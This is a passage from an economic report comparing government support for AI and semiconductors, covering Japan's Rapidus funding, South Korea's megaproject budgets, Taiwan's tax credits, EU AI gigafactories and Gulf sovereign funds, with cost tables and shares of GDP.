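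The 4 trillion yen is worth much less to companies than its face value. If all of it were guarantees, the benefit would be about 0.5 trillion yen at the European Commission's rough rate of 13%. The whole plan would then be worth 6.5 trillion yen, or 0.9 trillion a year over seven years.

The industry ministry's support for chips and AI nearly quadrupled to about 1.23 trillion yen in Japan's fiscal 2026 budget, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus secures $1.7 billion from Japan’s government and private investors*. This overstates the real increase, because Japan had previously paid for most chip support through supplementary budgets.

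| Purpose | Fiscal 2026 | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Research at the chipmaker Rapidus | 631.5 billion yen | Commissioned research |
| Rapidus shares | 150 billion yen | State ownership |
| AI models, data and robotics | about 387 billion yen | Mostly research funding |
| Other | about 60 billion yen | Mixed |

Only about a third of the budget is for AI itself. Rapidus alone gets nearly two thirds.

### Would Rapidus exist without the state?

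Eight Japanese companies founded Rapidus in 2022 to bring advanced chipmaking back to Japan. Rapidus plans to make 2-nanometre chips at a factory on the northern island of Hokkaido, using technology licensed from IBM.

Reports differ on when state support for Rapidus reaches 2.6 trillion yen ($16 billion). TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026), a Taiwanese report based on the broadcaster NHK, said in June that the government had already provided that sum. Ferra.ru's *Япония выделила 16 миллиардов долларов на развитие чипов стартапа Rapidus* (2026) says support will reach it by March 2027. The later date is more likely, because the sum seems to include this year's entire research budget. It also includes 250 billion yen of shares.

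Private investors have contributed far less to Rapidus than the government has. Rapidus (2026) reported raising 167.6 billion yen from 32 companies in February, on top of 7.3 billion at its founding. Together, these sums are about 6% of the combined public and private total. The 32 companies include the state-owned Development Bank of Japan and SoftBank, the lead financier of Stargate.

The founders' investment of 7.3 billion yen, about $46 million, is the best guide to what Rapidus would have been without state funding. That could pay for a small research company but not a factory, and reaching mass production will cost an estimated 4 trillion yen. Private companies may have invested less because they expected the state to pay, but it is hard to believe that they would have replaced more than a small part of the state's money.

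Banks are also waiting for the state to invest in Rapidus. The industry ministry plans to buy another 400 billion yen of shares by fiscal 2029, which would make it easier for the company to borrow, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026). In fiscal 2027 and 2028 the government will also build factory facilities itself and exchange them for shares, Tech Times reports. Rapidus is not listed on a stock exchange, so the grant equivalent of these purchases is uncertain. They may turn out to be ordinary investments if the company succeeds, but they will have been grants if it fails.

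The Japanese government has more control over Rapidus than the US government has over Intel. It started with about 10% of the votes, similar to the American stake in Intel, but it can convert its other shares into a voting majority if Rapidus runs into financial trouble. It also holds a "golden share" that lets it veto major decisions.

Rapidus does not yet mass-produce any chips but aims to start in fiscal 2027. Its chief executive says that more than 60 companies are discussing designs for AI, robots and devices that run AI locally. It plans to reach about 25,000 wafers a month within a year of starting. A wafer holds roughly 60 processors of the largest size, so if half of them worked, the factory could make 9 million a year. This is an upper limit because many customers want other chips and TSMC has a head start at 2 nanometres. For 2023 to 2026, Rapidus therefore counts toward the broad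 total for chips but not the narrow total for AI.

### South Korea's budget reaches Apollo's share of GDP

The South Korean government proposed spending 21.3 trillion won ($16 billion, at 1,325 won to the dollar) in its 2027 budget on three "megaprojects" in semiconductors, AI data centres and physical AI (AI that controls machines such as robots and cars). That is 97.2% more than in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget* (2026), which implies about 10.8 trillion won for 2026.

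South Korea's GDP is roughly 2,700 trillion won, so the megaprojects would take about 0.4% of it in 2026 and 0.8% in 2027, matching the peak shares of the Manhattan Project and Apollo. However, much of the money is a subsidy for supply security, which greatly limits the comparison. For example, 1.9 trillion won would provide power and water for four chip factories that Samsung and SK hynix plan in the southwest, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea sets $15.6 billion budget for chips and AI initiatives in 2027*.

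The National Assembly passed the budget on 2 December 2026. It added 4.1 trillion won to the proposed total of 821 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026), so it probably did not make deep cuts to the megaprojects.

The science ministry will spend 9.4 trillion won ($7.1 billion) on AI itself in 2027, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Science Ministry sets 2027 budget at $22.5B with focus on AI transformation*. That is 0.35% of GDP, still close to the Manhattan Project's peak share. The figure includes some research on AI chips and may overlap with the megaprojects, so adding the two figures could count some spending twice.

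Of the 9.4 trillion won, 4.6 trillion is for GPUs (the main type of AI chip), data and training people. In his November budget speech, President Lee Jae Myung gave a similar figure of 4.7 trillion won for frontier AI projects. He called the country's own AI model "a national strategic asset", according to The Straits Times' *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027*.

South Korea's government chose five teams to develop national AI models in August 2025, intending to drop the weaker ones in stages. It supports them with processors and data, and plans to supply 10,000 GPUs for the national model in 2027. In 2025 it spent 1.46 trillion won on about 13,000 GPUs, or 112 million won ($85,000) each including servers. At that price, another 10,000 might cost 1.1 trillion won. Even if each new GPU equals five H100s, the 10,000 would provide about 1% of the compute planned for OpenAI's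 New Mexico site.

South Korea's Public Growth Fund has a target of 150 trillion won ($113 billion) over five years. When the government announced it in 2025, it planned to raise half from a state fund that issues government-guaranteed bonds and half from private finance. It earmarked about 30 trillion won for AI and 21 trillion for chips.

South Korea's Public Growth Fund had approved 28.3 trillion won by late November 2026, according to 도's *국민성장펀드, 현대차·대한항공 첨단사업 지원⋯총 4.3조 승인* (2026). It had given AI-related firms more than 8 trillion won of support and plans to give them over 10 trillion won in 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Public Growth Fund to invest over $7.55 bil. in key AI-related sectors* (2026).

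Little of the headline figure is a subsidy. In one of the largest deals, for example, Hyundai Motor Group is setting up a company to buy about 20,000 GPUs and lease them to its carmakers.

| Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Hyundai companies, shares | 225 billion won |
| State fund, shares | 216 billion won |
| State fund, low-interest loans | 1,000 billion won |
| Private lenders, loans | 763 billion won |
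| Total | 2,204 billion won |

The state fund provides 55% of the money. If it pays a fair price for its shares and its loans give Hyundai a benefit worth 12% of their face value, the subsidy is about 120 billion won, or 5% of the headline amount.

In February 2025 South Korea's National Assembly raised the tax credit for large companies' investment in chip plants from 15% to 20%. Samsung, SK hynix, their suppliers and local governments expect to invest more than $576 billion in new chip projects, according to The Standard's *South Korea to launch US$3.5 billion chip fund*. If all of it qualified, the credit would cost up to $115 billion, seven times the 2027 megaproject budget. The real cost will be lower because some of the spending won't qualify and companies may build less, but the credit could still become the state's largest support for chips.

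South Korea's chipmakers are paying for much of this themselves. The government expects 162.3 trillion won of additional tax revenue in 2027, largely because of the semiconductor boom. That is more than seven times what it plans to spend on the megaprojects. It will put the windfall into a new Future Fund, which will probably start with at least 200 trillion won, according to The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026). The opposition had wanted to use the money to repay public debt. The fund will support AI among other aims, including regional development, so not all of it should be counted as an AI commitment.

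### Taiwan subsidises through the tax system

Taiwan's government helps chipmakers mainly by taxing them less. Under its Statute for Industrial Innovation, a company that invests heavily in research can deduct from its tax bill 25% of its spending on advanced research and 5% of its spending on advanced manufacturing equipment. TSMC spent about NT$204 billion on research in 2024. If all of it had qualified, the research credit would have been worth NT$51 billion ($1.6 billion).

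A tax credit like this suits TSMC but would be useless to Rapidus, which has no profits to tax. Taiwan and Japan subsidize chipmakers differently largely because Taiwan is trying to keep a successful industry, while Japan is trying to create one.

Direct grants would also make little difference to TSMC, which in January 2026 planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion that year. Taiwan's national AI infrastructure programme, the "Ten New AI Major Infrastructure Projects", has a budget of about NT$190 billion ($6 billion) for 2025 to 2028, which is about as much as TSMC invests in six weeks. Most of the budget is for AI itself, including computing centres, robotics and skills.

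Taiwan's government owns about 6% of TSMC, what remains of the stake it bought when the company started in 1987. The stake is now worth far more than any subsidy in this section, but it isn't new spending on AI.

### What the three promised the United States

All three governments also promised investment in the United States in return for lower tariffs. Japan's and Taiwan's pledges are many times larger than their domestic programmes. So far Japanese lenders have approved about 2% of Japan's pledge, and South Korea has paid less than 1% of its own.

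| | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | $550 billion | $350 billion | $250 billion of company investment and $250 billion of credit guarantees |
| Main source | State bank loans, and private loans with state insurance | State investment corporation for $200 billion, mixed finance for $150 billion of shipbuilding | Companies, with state guarantees |
| Latest known stage | $11.0 billion of loans approved by September 2026 | $2.4 billion paid on 1 October 2026 | Applications for guarantees due to open from July 2026 |

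Japanese officials assume that the Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC), a state bank, will provide about a third of the money for Japanese investment in the United States. Private banks would lend most of the rest, with insurance from a state agency. *対米投資のJBIC事業規模10兆円、財務省が圧縮を論点に 融資承諾は見込み総額の約8.4％* (春夏冬, 2026) reports finance ministry figures for September 2026 that show $10.97 billion of approved loans, including $3.66 billion from JBIC. The approved loans cover about 8% of the $130 billion that the seven projects announced so far could cost.

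Of the loans approved so far under Japan's pledge, $10.5 billion (96%) is for gas power plants in Ohio, Pennsylvania and Texas. All three should supply AI data centres, according to Mint's *How a trade deal With Japan could change the face of US*.

The cost to the Japanese budget is much smaller than the loans. By law, JBIC can lend only when it expects full repayment, and its total credit can't exceed 11 times its capital. It has asked the state for 378 billion yen ($2.4 billion) of extra capital for fiscal 2027, which would in principle allow 4.2 trillion yen of lending. The finance ministry has questioned the request because projects are moving more slowly than planned. The approved loans and insurance have a grant equivalent of about $1.4 billion, based on the European Commission's rough percentages.

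Even the lenders for Japan's $550 billion investment in the United States may not be Japanese. Japan's banks find long-term dollars expensive, and American banks including JPMorgan were close to joining the financing in July 2026, according to 金融界's *美日传大消息！路透：摩根大通等银行拟助力日本5500亿美元对美投资融资* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Japan would then be insuring American loans to American projects.

**South Korea.** A state corporation will channel the $200 billion part of the pledge into projects that the US president selects. The first payment, $2.4 billion, covers about a tenth of the cost of a 6.5 GW gas plant for AI data centres in Texas, according to The Korea Times' *Seoul sent $2.4 bil. to Washington for Texas energy project* (2026). The payment equals 0.12% of South Korea's GDP.

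The two governments capped these payments at $20 billion a year, according to The Korea Times' *Seoul, Washington pick Texas power plant as 1st project under strategic investment* (2026). Paying the full $20 billion would cost South Korea about 1% of its GDP each year, a larger share than the United States spent on Apollo, though the projects also include nuclear reactors and possibly a gas pipeline in Alaska. Mondaq's *South Korea's US$200 Billion U.S. Program* reports that the agreement isn't binding and that Seoul can decline to fund a project after consulting Washington.

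**Taiwan.** The $250 billion of company investment includes $100 billion that TSMC had already announced for Arizona in 2025. The state's part is a programme of credit guarantees for Taiwanese companies investing in the United States, described in Focus Taiwan's *Applications for U.S. investment credit guarantee program to start in July* (2026). The $250 billion for guarantees is a ceiling, so it is a poor guide to the programme's likely cost.

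The same money can appear in several totals. The $33.3 billion Ohio plant counts towards Japan's pledge, American announcements of foreign investment and the power supply for Stargate. It should be counted once, under Japan, and only $5.9 billion of it has loan approval so far. TSMC's Arizona spending is company money and belongs in neither government's total, although TSMC's American grants count as US spending. JBIC's new capital supports its loans, so adding the two would also count the same money twice.

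### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan in one row each

| | Headline | Legally committed | Paid out | Annual average | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 10 trillion yen ($63 billion) to fiscal 2030 | 3.8 trillion yen ($24 billion) for Rapidus and TSMC | Not published | 0.9 trillion yen ($5.8 billion) | 0.14% |
| South Korea | 1,800 trillion won ($1.35 trillion) over ten years | 20 trillion won ($15 billion) for 2026 and 2027 | Not published | 16 trillion won ($12 billion) | 0.6%, or 0.8% in 2027 |
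| Taiwan | NT$190 billion ($6 billion) over four years | Voted year by year | Not published | NT$48 billion to NT$98 billion ($1.5 billion to $3.1 billion) | 0.16% to 0.33% |

South Korea's headline figure comes from a June 2026 plan described in TVN24's *Rekordowy budżet na 2027 rok. "Wzrost dla narodu*. It averages 180 trillion won a year, more than a fifth of the national budget, so most of the money must come from companies. The committed sum is the 10.8 trillion won for 2026 plus the science ministry's 9.4 trillion for 2027. The average uses the full megaproject budgets and assumes that the Assembly kept the 2027 proposal intact.

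South Korea's average leaves out the chip tax credit and the growth fund. Taiwan's high figure includes the largest research credit TSMC could have claimed in 2024. All three averages exclude the American pledges. Adding Japan's pledges would raise its total by a one-off $1.4 billion in grant equivalent, about 0.03% of GDP.

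## European Union AI gigafactories and other public computing programmes

The European Union (EU) has a small budget of its own, so it tries to use public money to attract private investment. Its headline figures are large, but the public part is often small. Leverage is the headline figure divided by the public money in it, so a €10 billion programme with €2 billion of public money has a leverage of 5.

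High leverage, meaning several private euros for each public one, indicates less state mobilization because the state provides only a small share of the money. Officials like high leverage because it suggests that public money attracts private investment. The leverage ratio is much higher if only the EU's contribution counts as public money than if national contributions count too.

### From InvestAI to seven sites

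Commission President Ursula von der Leyen launched InvestAI at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. The initiative aims to mobilise €200 billion, including a new €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories (European Commission, *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment*, 2025). Companies and investors had pledged about €150 billion of the total. Even if the other €50 billion were all public money, the total would be four times the public contribution.

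A gigafactory is a data centre big enough to train very large AI models and run them for many users. The EU originally planned four, each with around 100,000 of the latest AI chips. It was already supporting smaller centres called AI factories. There are now 19 of these in 16 countries, with a total investment of €2.6 billion according to the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which buys supercomputers on behalf of the EU and participating countries.

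EuroHPC JU had no legal basis for funding gigafactories until January 2026, when *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* provided one. The regulation allows the EU to pay up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, or buy computing time worth the same amount. National governments must at least match the EU's contribution. The companies that build the site pay for everything else, including its running costs.

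EuroHPC JU opened the call for bids on 30 July 2026. It plans to support up to seven sites, with up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments and at least €20 billion from private investors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. Eighteen countries have signed up to buy computing time jointly with EuroHPC JU.

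The schedule has slipped several times. The Commission once expected to choose the sites by the end of 2025, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). Bids were later due on 12 November 2026, but EuroHPC JU moved the deadline to 3 December for large sites and 4 February 2027 for medium ones. Its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that some governments needed more time to get the money through their national budgets. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that the deadline for large sites was extended again, to 30 December.

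Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called the November delay "very regrettable" but hoped projects could start within a year. Each site then has up to 18 months to begin operating, and public payments start only once it is operating. The first payment may therefore not come until 2028, three years after the announcement.

### The public money in one site

EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) sets the ceilings for each site. The table assumes that national governments match the EU's contribution exactly.

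| | Medium site (up to four) | Large site (up to three) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size, phase 1 | 25,000 H100 equivalents | 40,000 H100 equivalents |
| EU money, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU and national money, phase 1 | €200 million | €400 million |
| Minimum size, phase 2 | 75,000 H100 equivalents | 100,000 H100 equivalents |
| EU money, both phases | up to €500 million | up to €1 billion |
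| EU and national money, both phases | up to €1 billion | up to €2 billion |

Only the phase 1 money is firm. The EU's share of phase 2, about €4 billion across the seven sites, depends on its 2028–34 budget, which the member states and the European Parliament had not agreed when the call opened. For a large site, the firm public money is €400 million over five years, or €80 million a year. The €400 million is 8% to 10% of the €4 billion to €5 billion that EuroHPC JU expects a site to cost at minimum.

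A large site will probably not receive the full €2 billion even if the phase 2 money arrives. The EU pays at most 17% of the cost of computing equipment, so a site would need €5.9 billion of equipment to receive the EU's full €1 billion. That is more than EuroHPC JU's minimum estimate for a whole site. If a site costs €5 billion and equipment takes 80% of that, as in the Bank of America estimate for data centres, the EU can pay at most €680 million, and the public total would be about €1.4 billion. Bidders could claim more by building larger sites.

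The cap also explains the programme's advertised leverage of 3 (€30 billion divided by €10 billion). If the EU and national governments each pay 17% of the equipment costs, their combined share is 34%, which gives a leverage of 2.9. The advertised figure therefore mostly follows from the funding rule and is poor evidence of how much private money the programme will attract. *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (Open Future, 2026) and *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) both point out that the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion. Counting only that money and the national match, €2 billion in total, leverage is 15.

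Some of the "private" money will also come from companies that governments control or partly own. In Italy, the likely bidders include Poste Italiane (post), TIM (telecoms, now controlled by Poste), Eni (energy) and Leonardo (defence), according to Key4biz's *Gigafactory AI, più che le città si candidano le partecipate di Stato*. The Spanish government and the regional government of Catalonia are members of Spain's consortium. Counting such money as public would lower the ratio of private to public money, but nobody can calculate by how much until the winners publish their finances.

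Little of the EU's €1 billion counts as new money, because it comes from research and digital programmes that existed before InvestAI. The 2026 regulation also let governments use leftover funds from the EU's pandemic recovery programme for their share.

### The Chips Act as a test

The Commission had earlier made a similar claim for the European Chips Act of 2023, saying it would mobilise €43 billion of public and private investment by 2030. A later headline figure was €86 billion. These totals are about 10 and 19 times the Commission's own contribution of €4.5 billion.

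Those ratios are misleading because national governments provide most of the public money. In Dresden, a joint venture led by TSMC is building a factory for more than €10 billion, of which Germany is paying €5 billion, a leverage of about 2. Intel planned a €30 billion factory in Magdeburg with about €10 billion of German aid, a leverage of 3, but cancelled it in July 2025 in the same cutbacks that slowed its construction in Ohio.

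The act's main goal was to raise the EU's share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030. The European Court of Auditors considered this very unlikely, and the Commission's own forecast was 11.7%, up from 9.8% in 2022. Private investment did follow public money in Dresden, but only where a government paid about half the cost. Public money covers a smaller share of the cost of the gigafactories.

All 27 member states signed a declaration in September 2025 calling for a stronger successor to the Chips Act. Most of the money for this successor, usually known as Chips Act 2.0, would have to come from the EU's 2028–34 budget, so it would compete for funds with the second phase of the gigafactories. Until governments agree on that budget, any spending figure announced for the new act will be a target.

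### Britain, France, Canada and India

The dates in the table are those of the announcements, and later budgets may have changed the sums.

| | Headline | Public money | Leverage | Paid out | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £2 billion for its AI action plan | £2 billion | 1 | At least £225 million, for the Isambard-AI supercomputer | June 2025 |
| France | €109 billion for AI, mostly data centres | About €2.5 billion, from an older programme | 44 | Unclear | February 2025 |
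| Canada | C$2 billion for computing over five years | C$2 billion | 1 | Unclear | April 2024 |
| India | ₹104 billion ($1.25 billion) over five years | ₹104 billion | 1 | Unclear, but the first-year budget fell from ₹5.5 billion to ₹1.7 billion | March 2024 |

France's figure is by far the largest and involves the state least. President Macron announced it two days before InvestAI, and it consists of investors' pledges, including Emirati money for a data-centre campus. The €2.5 billion comes from France 2030, an investment plan that predates the announcement. Agence Europe reports that France is among the countries backing a medium site in the gigafactory call.

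Britain would look similar if its government had added private pledges to its public spending. American technology companies pledged £31 billion of investment in the country in September 2025, and adding that to the £2 billion would have raised the leverage from 1 to about 16 without any change in public spending.

Canada's 2025 budget offered C$926 million for public AI computing, but C$800 million of that was relabelled money set aside in 2024. Private companies own most of the chips in India's programme, and the government pays part of the rent for approved users, much as Shanghai does with its vouchers.

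Spread over their terms, these programmes cost about 0.02% of GDP a year in Britain, 0.01% in Canada and 0.006% in India.

### Are the gigafactories the right size?

Supporters mainly argue that Europe needs computing power that foreigners don't control. Virkkunen has called access to it "a strategic necessity", according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. The European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 AI companies, backs the sites for the same reason in *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026). The tender rules require an EU-controlled company to lead each project and keep the site's core data inside the EU. A public body must approve changes of ownership and any sensitive access by users from outside the EU. These powers are stronger than those the US government has over Intel.

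The sites will still depend on American companies. The Commission has signed letters of intent for AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to supply the chips. The tender rules also let large customers, such as foreign cloud companies, run their part of a site outside the main sovereignty rules. If the US government blocked exports, chips already installed would keep working, but the sites couldn't expand. The Commission hopes that steady demand will eventually encourage European chip design, but that wouldn't help the first seven sites.

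Critics who say the gigafactories are too small have a good case. At their minimum sizes, the seven sites together would have 600,000 H100 equivalents, about 12% of what Epoch AI projects for OpenAI's New Mexico site by late 2028. EuroHPC JU set the minimum for a gigafactory at three to four times the capacity of Europe's most powerful AI factory, the German supercomputer JUPITER, which has about 24,000 H100 equivalents. The requirement is also weaker than in 2025, when the plan was for each gigafactory to have 100,000 of the latest chips. The minimum is now counted in H100 equivalents, so 20,000 new chips would be enough if each equals five H100s.

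The power requirements suggest that the sites could be bigger than this. A large site must be able to supply 150 megawatts in phase 2, although bidders can argue for less. At the 550 watts per H100 equivalent that AI 2027 projects for 2027, 150 megawatts would run about 270,000 H100 equivalents. The seven sites together would then have about 1.7 million, a third of the New Mexico total. A consortium could build more, but the EU's contribution wouldn't rise above the ceiling.

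By Berg and Ho's method, a 100-day training run at a large site with 100,000 H100 equivalents would perform about 7 × 10²⁶ operations. That is about 33 times their figure for GPT-4, compared with 5,700 times for their Apollo-sized project. Public buyers would also get computing time only in proportion to what they paid, and the companies would need to sell the rest.

It is uncertain who would buy the gigafactories' computing capacity. The Commission received 77 proposals when it had expected four or five, which shows that companies want to build with public support but is little evidence of demand from customers. Deutsche Telekom is considering a bid but remains wary of the economics, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*. The Commission argues that a guaranteed public customer makes it easier to raise private money. OpenAI's leases do this for its developers,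 but they cover most of a site for 20 years, whereas the firm public contracts cover about a tenth of a gigafactory's cost for five years.

Delay worsens the demand problem, because companies that need compute in 2027 will rent it elsewhere. German investors interested in Portugal's bid are also worried about bureaucracy, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026).

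Universities, public agencies and small companies mostly need to adapt and run models, and a site with 75,000 H100 equivalents would give them far more computing power than they have now. The Council, however, justified the programme by citing the needs of the next generation of frontier models. The sites look too small and too late for that purpose, unless the winning bidders build well beyond the minimum with their own money.

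### The European Union in two rows

| | Headline | Legally committed | Paid out | Annual average | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing | €200 billion (InvestAI) | €2.6 billion for AI factories, with up to €1 billion more budgeted for gigafactories | Nothing yet for gigafactories | €1.0 billion to €2.2 billion | 0.005% to 0.01% |
| Chips | €86 billion to 2030 | At least €9.5 billion | Not published | At least €1.2 billion | 0.006% |

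The AI average spreads the AI factories' €2.6 billion over the four years from 2024 to 2027 and adds the gigafactories' public money, spread over the 6.5 years of their contracts. The low figure counts €2 billion of the gigafactory money, and the high figure counts the full €10 billion. The chip row averages the Commission's €4.5 billion and Germany's aid to the Dresden factory over 2023 to 2030. It leaves out all other national aid, so the true figure is higher.

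## Sovereign wealth in the Gulf

Gulf governments put money into AI mainly through sovereign wealth funds, not ministries. A fund that buys shares expects a profit and can sell them later, so its investment is not spending in the same sense as a ministry's grant, which the government does not get back.

A sovereign fund's money doesn't always reach the AI company whose shares it buys. When the company issues new shares, it gets the cash and can buy chips with it, but when the fund buys existing shares, the cash goes to the sellers. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm, made at least one of its purchases of OpenAI shares from the company's employees, according to *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's first board meeting of 2026* (2026), a report by the Emirati state news agency WAM. Because the employees received the money, that purchase didn't fund any compute.

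The GDP shares below use rounded 2025 figures: $550 billion for the United Arab Emirates (UAE), $1.25 trillion for Saudi Arabia, $220 billion for Qatar and $160 billion for Kuwait.

### MGX and its stakes

The sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 founded MGX in 2024. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, also controls G42 and is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Unlike a traditional sovereign wealth fund, MGX also invests money from outside investors. It has closed a $49 billion fund with investors from Asia, Europe, the Middle East and North America, and plans to invest around $10 billion a year, according to NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund*.

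MGX co-led OpenAI's $122 billion funding round and Anthropic's $30 billion round, and it joined Anthropic's $65 billion round and xAI's $20 billion round. The four rounds total $237 billion, nearly five times the size of MGX's fund, so other investors must have supplied most of the money. The accounts of MGX's board meetings don't include the amounts it invested.

Its stake in Anthropic showed an unrealised gain of about $20 billion when the company began trading on 19 November 2026 (Varghese, 2026, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*). The gain equals 3.6% of the UAE's GDP but, like the rise in Intel's share price, it isn't spending on AI.

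MGX and its partners also acquired the American operator Aligned Data Centers and committed another $5 billion to expand it. Only the $5 billion adds capacity, since the purchase transferred ownership of existing buildings. MGX was also one of the first four investors in Stargate's American sites, and it plans a campus of up to 3 GW in France with the AI company Mistral and the French state bank Bpifrance. WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026) projected that companies in MGX's portfolio would have more than 8 GW under contract by the end of 2026, though contracted capacity may be years from operating.

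### The Abu Dhabi campus

In May 2025 Trump and the Emirati president announced a 5 GW data-centre campus near Abu Dhabi. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

Reports often confuse the Stargate UAE campus with its first phase, so it can be unclear which one a cost figure covers. *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) describes the project as 5 GW and reports that Omar Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, said it would cost more than $30 billion, up from about $20 billion in 2025. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives $30 billion for the first gigawatt alone. The second reading is far more plausible, because $30 billion for 5 GW would be $6 billion a gigawatt, about half of what SB Energy plans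 to spend per gigawatt at the start of its Ohio campus.

| Part of the campus | Capacity | Position |
|---|---|---|
| First buildings | 0.2 GW | Due in 2026, two buildings enclosed by August |
| Rest of Stargate UAE | 0.8 GW | Part of the current phase |
| Later phases | 4 GW | Planned only |

Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) put the capacity of the part of the campus opening in 2026 at 500 MW, but Khazna, the company building it, gives 200 MW. In late October it was still unclear how far construction had progressed, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). The campus therefore has no confirmed working capacity, and 200 MW would be 4% of its planned total.

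The Emirati state helps developers most with electricity. At full load, the campus's first gigawatt would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres did in 2025, and the full campus would use a quarter of what the whole country consumed. State-backed utilities are building a $980 million, 1 GW gas plant to supply data centres and a $6.1 billion solar and battery project designed to deliver 1 GW around the clock from 2027. Because state-backed bodies plan the power stations, the grid and much of the demand together, developers avoid the years of waiting that are common in the United States.

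### Saudi Arabia and Humain

The Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched the AI company Humain in May 2025 to build data centres, cloud services and Arabic-language models. In November 2026 the state-controlled oil company Aramco completed its purchase of 49% of Humain for $2.6 billion, leaving PIF with 51%. At that price, Humain is worth about $5.3 billion.

In EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026), consultant Jesse Marks offers two readings of the deal. Saudi Arabia may be lining up its energy, finance and technology institutions behind one company, with Aramco as both investor and customer. Alternatively, Humain may be struggling to attract private money, in which case the deal only moves risk between state-controlled bodies. Both can be true, and either way Aramco's cash lets Humain build more.

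Humain also borrows from the state. In January 2026 it agreed non-binding terms with Infra, a state infrastructure fund, for up to $1.2 billion in financing and 250 MW of data centres, according to Cyprus Mail's *Saudi’s Humain secures up to $1.2 billion to expand AI infrastructure* (2026). By November the two had signed loans of $667 million for 25 MW of GPUs and grid connections for up to 1 GW, as Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports. At the European Commission's example rate of 12%, the benefit of the loans to Humain is about $80 million.

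Humain is targeting 1.7 GW in 2027, 3 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. At Stargate UAE's $30 billion per gigawatt, the 2027 target alone would cost about $51 billion, and the Aramco money and the loans together cover 6% of that. Humain hopes to sign customers first and use their contracts to raise debt and outside equity, much as SB Energy uses OpenAI's leases.

Humain's signed deals are also small so far. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) describes a preliminary agreement with Nebius, an AI cloud company, for space at a planned campus in Neom on the Red Sea coast. Humain's expanded deal with Nvidia covers up to 84 MW, or about 27,000 GPUs, which is 5% of the 2027 target. Humain has set aside 50 MW of that, more than half, for an unnamed American customer. It also has data-centre agreements with xAI and AirTrunk, an operator backed by the investment firm Blackstone.

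### Qatar and Kuwait

The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) manages more than $580 billion and has invested in three Anthropic rounds since September 2025, Darasha reports in *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. It has also invested in xAI and the chip designers SambaNova and d-Matrix.

Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *قطر تستثمر 25 مليار دولار في الذكاء الاصطناعي* puts Qatar's AI investment at $25 billion in one year, which would be 11% of GDP. This figure is a poor basis for any estimate, because the article's text first applies it to technology as a whole, and the one deal it cites for 2025 is a $275 million round in which Qatar was one of several investors. The article also reports about $2.4 billion for AI incentives inside Qatar, which is closer to ordinary subsidy and equals 0.2% of GDP a year if spread over five years.

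At home, QIA offers start-ups subsidised computing from Qai, a state-backed company (Sergie, 2026, *Qatar offers AI compute to lure startups*). In December 2025 Qai and the Canadian investor Brookfield announced a $20 billion joint venture for AI infrastructure. The $20 billion is the venture's total, not Qatar's contribution.

Kuwait has the clearest figure for money already invested. Darasha's *Kuwait's KIA joins NVIDIA, Vistra and KKR in $10bln AI firm* reports that the country's sovereign wealth fund, the Kuwait Investment Authority (KIA), put about $9 billion into AI and digital industries over five years. That is $1.8 billion a year, or 1.1% of GDP, though "digital" covers more than AI. In 2026 KIA helped found Helix, which will build data centres and power plants. Helix's founders, including Nvidia and the investment firm KKR, committed more than $10 billion in total. CairoScene's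 *Kuwait Investment Authority to Acquire 80% Stake in xScale* (2026) reports that KIA agreed in December to buy 80% of xScale, which owns data centres in Dublin, Frankfurt, London and Paris.

### Large shares of GDP, small sums

| | Money invested | Contracts and plans | Pledge to the US, all industries | AI money a year, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Not published | About $10 billion a year through MGX, 5 GW campus | $1.4 trillion over ten years | Up to 1.8% |
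| Saudi Arabia | $2.6 billion from Aramco | $667 million of loans, 84 MW of Nvidia chips | $600 billion, later almost $1 trillion | 0.2% |
| Qatar | Not published | $2.4 billion of incentives, $20 billion joint venture | $500 billion over ten years | 0.2%, incentives only |
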